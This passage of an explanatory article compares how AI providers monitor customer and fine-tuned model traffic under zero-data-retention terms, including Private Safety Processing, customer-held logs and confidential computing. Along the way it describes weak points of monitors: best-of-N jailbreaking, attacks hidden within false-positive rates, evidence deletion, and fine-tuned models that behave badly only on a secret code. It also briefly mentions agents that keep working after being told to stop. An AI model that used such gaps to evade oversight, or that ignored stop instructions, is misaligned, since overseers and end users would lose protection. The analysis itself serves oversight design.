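| Default abuse monitoring | Prompts, responses and data derived from them, such as classifier results | Up to 30 days, or longer if the law requires it or OpenAI needs it to prevent harm | OpenAI, with no stated bar on staff review |
| Modified abuse monitoring | No prompts or responses in the abuse logs, though some features still store them | Depends on the feature | Nobody, for abuse monitoring |
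| Zero data retention | As above, and the main endpoints also stop storing responses | Eligible endpoints keep no text after the request | Nobody; automated checks run during the request |
| Zero data retention with Private Safety Processing | Alerts, while the text stays in storage that the customer controls | No period given | The customer and automated systems |
| Private retention with Private Safety Processing | Encrypted text on OpenAI's infrastructure, which may include flagged content and a sample of other requests | No period given | Automated systems, and staff only if the law requires it |
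| Safety retention | Text that classifiers flag as a possible violation | No period given | OpenAI staff |

Customers need OpenAI's approval for modified abuse monitoring or zero data retention. In return, they take responsibility for making their users follow OpenAI's policies and for any moderation and reporting that the law requires.

OpenAI can later move an approved customer to private retention or safety retention by making particular models ineligible for the stricter privacy terms. It reserves safety retention for cases where it reasonably needs the text to investigate or prevent severe risks. It notifies the customer in writing before either change. Honest customers need that notice because they may have promised their own end users that nobody stores their words, but it also lets a fraudster stop before the change takes effect.

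Safety retention also depends on the classifiers that select what to keep. The investment adviser's answers about retirement would probably raise no flag, so OpenAI's staff would have nothing to read. Private retention is a little better here because the automated review also receives a sample of requests. But the review would still have to look for slanted advice, and OpenAI doesn't mention whether it does.

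OpenAI's wording could help with aggregate tests, because it lists classifier results separately from customer content, and the stricter terms remove only customer content from the abuse logs. On a natural reading, OpenAI could still count how often a customer's model triggers a classifier without keeping any of the text. It is unclear whether OpenAI does this, and whether it would treat "recommended supplier A" in the same way.

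### Training data kept, outputs deleted

OpenAI applies these terms to endpoints, the addresses to which customers' software sends requests. The two endpoints that produce ordinary chat answers are eligible for zero data retention, but those for fine-tuning jobs and uploaded files are not. OpenAI keeps data from those endpoints until the customer deletes it, so it may hold all of a customer's training examples and none of the fine-tuned model's outputs.

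OpenAI's guide makes no exception for fine-tuned models. Customers call them through the same endpoints as the original models, so the same terms presumably apply.

The training file is useful even without the outputs, as Egler and colleagues' auditing agent showed. But a provider couldn't learn from the investment company's file how many people received the slanted advice, or what instructions the company added later.

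The customer can also delete the file. When the abuse logs expire 30 days later, the fine-tuned weights may be the only evidence left. The provider can still query the model with its own prompts, but querying alone was almost useless to the auditing agent.

Customers who want OpenAI to store their data in Europe have to use one of the alternatives to default abuse monitoring. Fine-tuning of GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 is eligible for regional storage. A European pharmacy chain that chose European storage would therefore leave OpenAI with fewer records to search than an American chain on the default terms.

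These details will matter less at OpenAI as its fine-tuned models shut down. Microsoft, which will run such models for longer, lets approved customers opt out of its abuse monitoring. According to *enable zero data retention*, a page on Microsoft's question-and-answer site, these customers' text stays out of the abuse-monitoring logs and Microsoft's staff don't review it. The opt-out covers all requests to the approved Azure OpenAI resource, the customer's own instance of the service. This probably includes requests to fine-tuned models, although the page doesn't mention them.

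Microsoft's opt-out has a similar gap between inputs and outputs. Uploaded files, stored conversations and evaluation results can remain on the platform because the features that use them need to store data. The opt-out also doesn't affect the customer's own application logs, so the pharmacy chain might keep every conversation after Microsoft has deleted its copy.

### Anthropic's 30-day rule

Zero data retention became a public dispute in June 2026, when Anthropic stopped offering it for its strongest models. From 9 June, customers using Claude Mythos 5 or Claude Fable 5 had to let their prompts and outputs be stored for 30 days. The rule also applied when customers used the models through other companies' clouds. On Amazon's and Google's clouds, the stored text stayed with Amazon or Google.

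Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* gives several reasons for the change. In best-of-N jailbreaking, for example, an attacker sends hundreds of slight variations of a prompt, hoping that one will work. Each may look like a failed or clumsy request, but the series is obviously an attack. Classifiers can also sometimes detect espionage and data extortion only by examining many requests together.

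By default, no Anthropic staff could read the stored text. If an automated system flagged any of it, a small group of approved reviewers could open the flagged text, and each access went into a log that they couldn't alter. Anthropic would delete the text after 30 days unless its systems had flagged it or the law required keeping it longer.

Many business customers still couldn't accept this. According to Help Net Security's *Anthropic's Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud* (2026), they would have had to notify their own customers, rework contracts and satisfy internal rules on sensitive data before another company could hold that data. They objected less to the review itself than to who would do it. A law firm's staff may already have clearance to read its privileged documents, and a drug company's staff to read its safety reports, but a reviewer at Anthropic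 doesn't have that clearance.

Anthropic predicted that the policy would "be unpopular with customers who have come to expect zero retention", according to a company report that Metz quotes in *Anthropic introduces zero data retention option for firms using advanced AI*. In the same report, Anthropic described the policy as a real risk to its business, especially if competitors didn't adopt similar policies.

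Anthropic's argument for keeping some record is sound, because nobody can recognise a series of requests if only the last one is kept. Its argument for 30 days is weaker. Help Net Security points out that Anthropic asked for storage over a "meaningful period" without showing that the period had to be 30 days. A patient attacker could also spread the work over two months. As Engadget's *Anthropic softens its data retention policy for Mythos and Fable model use* reports, Anthropic didn't extend the rule to its latest Opus model, so some powerful models remained available without it.

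### OpenAI's Private Safety Processing

OpenAI answered on 19 August with a preview of a system that would look for patterns while the customer kept the text. OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) describes how Private Safety Processing works:

1. OpenAI's existing automated checks examine each exchange by itself.
2. The text goes into storage that the customer controls. OpenAI was also developing a version that keeps the text on its own infrastructure, encrypted with keys that only the customer holds.
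3. An automated system reads related exchanges together and looks for signs of misuse.
4. If it finds a problem, the customer receives a full alert. OpenAI receives only the category and severity.
5. OpenAI decides whether to act against the account. The customer can investigate in its own records and, if it wants to appeal, choose what to share with OpenAI.

According to The Next Web's *OpenAI previews Private Safety Processing to keep zero data retention*, the third step could, for example, find several requests that may each look like ordinary research but together suggest that someone is preparing a cyberattack. The system can also look for people who coordinate across accounts and for AI agents that keep working after their users have told them to stop.

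The term "zero data retention" can mislead an end user because it describes only what the provider keeps. Customers who use Private Safety Processing have to set up storage for it, so their cloud accounts may now hold conversations that nobody stored before. Gogia similarly argues that zero data retention moves the burden of keeping evidence for investigations to the customer.

When the evidence moves to storage that the customer controls, a customer who is committing fraud has a reason to delete or change it. OpenAI's announcement doesn't explain how the system would detect tampering.

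One possible defence is for the provider to keep a short fingerprint of each exchange,

$$c = H(r \,\|\, x \,\|\, y),$$

where $x$ is the prompt, $y$ is the output and $r$ is a random number stored with the customer's copy. The function $H$ turns all three into a fixed-length code, from which nobody can practically recover the text. If the customer later shares the exchange, the provider can recalculate the code to see whether anyone has changed it. A code with no matching exchange means that something is missing. The random number prevents the provider from guessing a short output, such as "yes", and checking its guess against the code.

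### Anthropic's Enterprise Frontier Safeguards

Anthropic's own alternative, Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, followed on 1 September. It still requires prompts and outputs to be kept for 30 days, but the customer can store them in its own Amazon, Microsoft or Google cloud account, encrypted with its own keys. Anthropic designed the system with more than 100 customers, including every American bank that regulators class as systemically important worldwide. These were large buyers with an interest in the result, so their approval doesn't show that customers in general, or end users, would approve.

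An early version began reaching customers on 23 November. Jon Turow, who leads safeguards for Anthropic's strongest models, told Metz that Anthropic's software, run by the cloud service, would make occasional 15-minute scans of the stored text. If the software found a possible problem, the customer would receive an alert with details of the conversations involved. Anthropic would also receive an alert, but couldn't open the text.

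The scans look for attempts to develop cyber or biological weapons, agents that act destructively, and stolen credentials. This design works well for stolen credentials. Someone who steals a bank's access key can send requests that each look ordinary, and only a comparison with the bank's usual traffic reveals the change. The bank also has a strong reason to investigate because it is the victim.

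TechRadar's *Fable enterprise user data won't be retained by Anthropic* quotes Anthropic on what regulated customers wanted: "the person doing that review needs to be one of their own". Having their own staff do the review resolves the customers' main objection, but Help Net Security notes that a regulated firm's security team now has to staff the queue of alerts itself.

According to Anthropic's *Covered Models*, Anthropic lets eligible customers use Fable with zero data retention for their own internal applications while they wait for the new system. This looks like a concession to commercial pressure, since the company argued in June that it needed stored text to detect serious misuse. The concession is limited because it is temporary, classifiers still check requests as they arrive, and Anthropic can withdraw it after misuse.

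Anthropic's new rules do not cover customers' fine-tuned models. They apply only to the six Mythos and Fable models on the company's list, none of which is a fine-tuned version.

It is less clear whether OpenAI's system covers fine-tuned models. The chat endpoints that serve fine-tuned models are eligible for private retention with Private Safety Processing, and OpenAI doesn't exclude those models. But OpenAI built the system for its frontier models, and the models that customers can tune are older. A provider could use either design to monitor fine-tuned models. It would have to add harms such as slanted advice to the patterns the software looks for, and decide who should receive the alert when the customer caused the harm.

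### Processing that the provider can't see

Under zero data retention, the provider's servers still handle readable text while the model produces an answer. On 25 November, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, announced a trial of a system meant to prevent this. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI Starts Testing Private Inference*, explains that prompts and responses stay encrypted while specially isolated hardware processes them. OpenAI was testing the system with a small group of business customers.

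The technique is known as confidential computing. The hardware produces a signed record of the program it has loaded, and the customer's software sends the text only if that record matches the expected program. The program then processes the text inside the isolated environment, where the server's operators can't read it.

Output monitoring would still be possible. The provider could put a classifier inside the same environment and let only an alert leave it. The original model could also run there, with the program comparing both answers and releasing only a running total. Anything that needs a person to read outputs would become much harder, including the routine review of a few flagged answers to check whether the classifier still works.

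Changing the monitor would also take more care. If the provider updates its classifier to catch a new kind of fraud, the loaded program no longer matches the customer's record, and someone has to confirm that the new version doesn't also copy out the text. In *Improving Safety with Privacy*, Tetali, who leads the OpenAI team that builds this kind of infrastructure, lists software updates, appeals and incidents among the unsolved difficulties of these designs.

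A customer gains little from a signed record if nobody outside the company can inspect the program behind it. According to *OpenPcc* (2026), the privacy claims of Google's comparable system, Private AI Compute, are hard to verify because Google publishes neither the source code nor a finished program for inspection. Gogia likewise sees verification, rather than feasibility, as the hard part of OpenAI's Private Safety Processing. Publishing the monitor's code would help customers, but it would also help the fraudster work out what the monitor misses.

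### The end user who agreed to none of this

Customers negotiated these arrangements with providers, and Anthropic's 100 design partners were companies. A parent who asks the pharmacy's assistant about a painkiller took no part in those negotiations. She did not agree to the fine-tuning that put the wrong dose in the answer, and she may not know that the assistant runs on a fine-tuned GPT-4.1, that a provider's classifier checks her question, or that her words may stay in a cloud account for 30 days.

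The parent would probably prefer that strangers not read about her child's illness, but she would certainly want someone to notice the wrong dose. Running totals and automatic checks serve both interests fairly well. Storing every conversation long-term protects her only if someone examines the records for that kind of harm.

European data protection law, chiefly the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), limits the storage of monitoring records that contain personal data. An organisation needs a lawful basis and a specific purpose for handling the data, and it may keep the data only as long as that purpose requires. The law still allows monitoring, but a provider that stores text for 30 days to find defined kinds of misuse has a much better case than one that keeps everything for years in case a pattern turns up.

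The GDPR also distinguishes between the organisation that decides why and how to use personal data, normally the pharmacy chain, and one that processes the data on its behalf, normally the provider. If the provider stores conversations for its own safety purposes, it may become responsible for that use itself and have to inform the people concerned. Apeksha Kaushik, an analyst at Gartner, told CBINEWS that designs with zero data retention may help companies meet such requirements, depending on the details of the design.

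People can also ask an organisation for a copy of their personal data. An end user of the investment adviser could get her own conversation this way, but not other people's, so she still couldn't see that everyone who mentions retirement hears about the same fund. If the provider keeps no text, only the investment company has the conversations that would show this pattern.

### Health records, child abuse images and the EU's code

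In the United States, a pharmacy that passes patients' information to a technology company generally needs a business associate agreement under HIPAA, the main federal health-privacy law. OpenAI signs these agreements. Under private retention or safety retention, it lets customers who have one process patient information through eligible endpoints, even though it may store the text. Storing records for monitoring is therefore compatible in principle with health-privacy law.

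OpenAI's fine-tuning endpoint isn't eligible for private retention or safety retention, and OpenAI keeps its data until the customer deletes it. Before uploading ten years of staff replies as a training file, the pharmacy chain would have to check whether its agreement covers the file. It would be safer to remove names and other identifying details first, and a model doesn't need them to learn how to answer questions about painkillers.

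Child sexual abuse material is the clearest exception to zero data retention. American law requires companies such as OpenAI to report apparent cases. OpenAI scans images and files when customers submit them, and if a classifier flags an image, the company keeps it for manual review regardless of the customer's retention terms. This exception for images submitted to a model does not extend to harmful text that a monitor flags in the model's outputs.

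A better classifier can reduce how many innocent images people have to review. In November, OpenAI released a new classifier to vetted organisations. OpenAI's early internal tests suggested that people would need to review 48% fewer images to find roughly the same number of abusive ones, according to Business Standard's *OpenAI steps up child safety with new image classifier and ChatGPT warnings*. OpenAI also published guidance for developers on detecting and reporting such material, which matters to customers on the stricter privacy terms because they have accepted responsibility for any reporting duties that apply to them.

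Companies that sign the safety chapter of the European Union's 2025 General-Purpose AI Code of Practice commit to monitoring their most powerful models after release for systemic risks, such as help with biological weapons or large cyberattacks. The code is voluntary, but signatories can use it to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. The monitoring commitment concerns large-scale dangers, so a provider could follow it closely without ever checking whether a customer's fine-tuned model gives slanted investment advice.

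Once the AI Act's rules for high-risk systems apply, a company that uses a fine-tuned model to rank job applicants will generally have to keep the system's automatic logs for at least six months. A model provider with zero data retention might hold nothing from the same period. An investigator would then have to start with the company that ranked the applicants, which may be the party under suspicion.

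### Acting on an alert without the text

A provider that receives only a category and a severity can't read the output to check whether the alert is correct. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to monitor for AI misuse* noted in August that OpenAI had given few details about how it would handle false positives. This gap is serious because only 7% of alerts from the classifier in the earlier example were correct, so a provider that suspended customers after a single alert would be wrong more than nine times in ten.

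The number of alerts is more informative. In 10,000 outputs, the fraudster would set off thousands of alerts and an ordinary customer about ten, so the provider could tell them apart without reading the outputs.

A security company would be harder to distinguish from an attacker by the number of alerts in each category. Google DeepMind's probe wrongly flagged 6.7% of harmless security prompts. At that rate, 10,000 harmless prompts from the company would trigger about 670 alerts. If the monitor caught 80% of attacks, an attacker who hid about 825 of them among 10,000 otherwise ordinary requests would trigger almost the same number of alerts in the same category.

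The provider can check an alert on a fine-tuned model in two ways without reading the customer's traffic. It can compare the share of live outputs that the classifier flags with the share it flags in the training file, if the customer hasn't deleted the file. Similar shares suggest that the alerts come from the customer's normal work, while a much higher share in live traffic would be a reason to question the customer. The provider can also send the model its own prompts in the alert's category. This test would expose a model that readily writes bank scams, unless it does so only in response to a secret code.

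A customer who appeals chooses which text to show the provider. The investment company could share a dozen fair answers and leave out the rest. The provider could ask for every flagged exchange and use fingerprints to check that none is missing or altered. A refusal wouldn't prove guilt, because a bank or law firm may have no right to share the text. An independent reviewer with the necessary clearance could read it instead, and customers could agree to this in their contracts before any alert.

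How much the objection matters depends on the customer. The pharmacy chain employs people who can recognise a wrong dose, so it can judge a full alert better than the provider can. The software firm likewise has staff who can examine its own code. In these cases, sending the text to the customer and only a category to the provider protects privacy with little loss of safety.

Giving full alerts to the fraudster or the investment company is riskier. OpenAI could move such a customer to safety retention, but the customer would receive written notice first, and the outputs behind the first alerts would still be in the customer's own storage.
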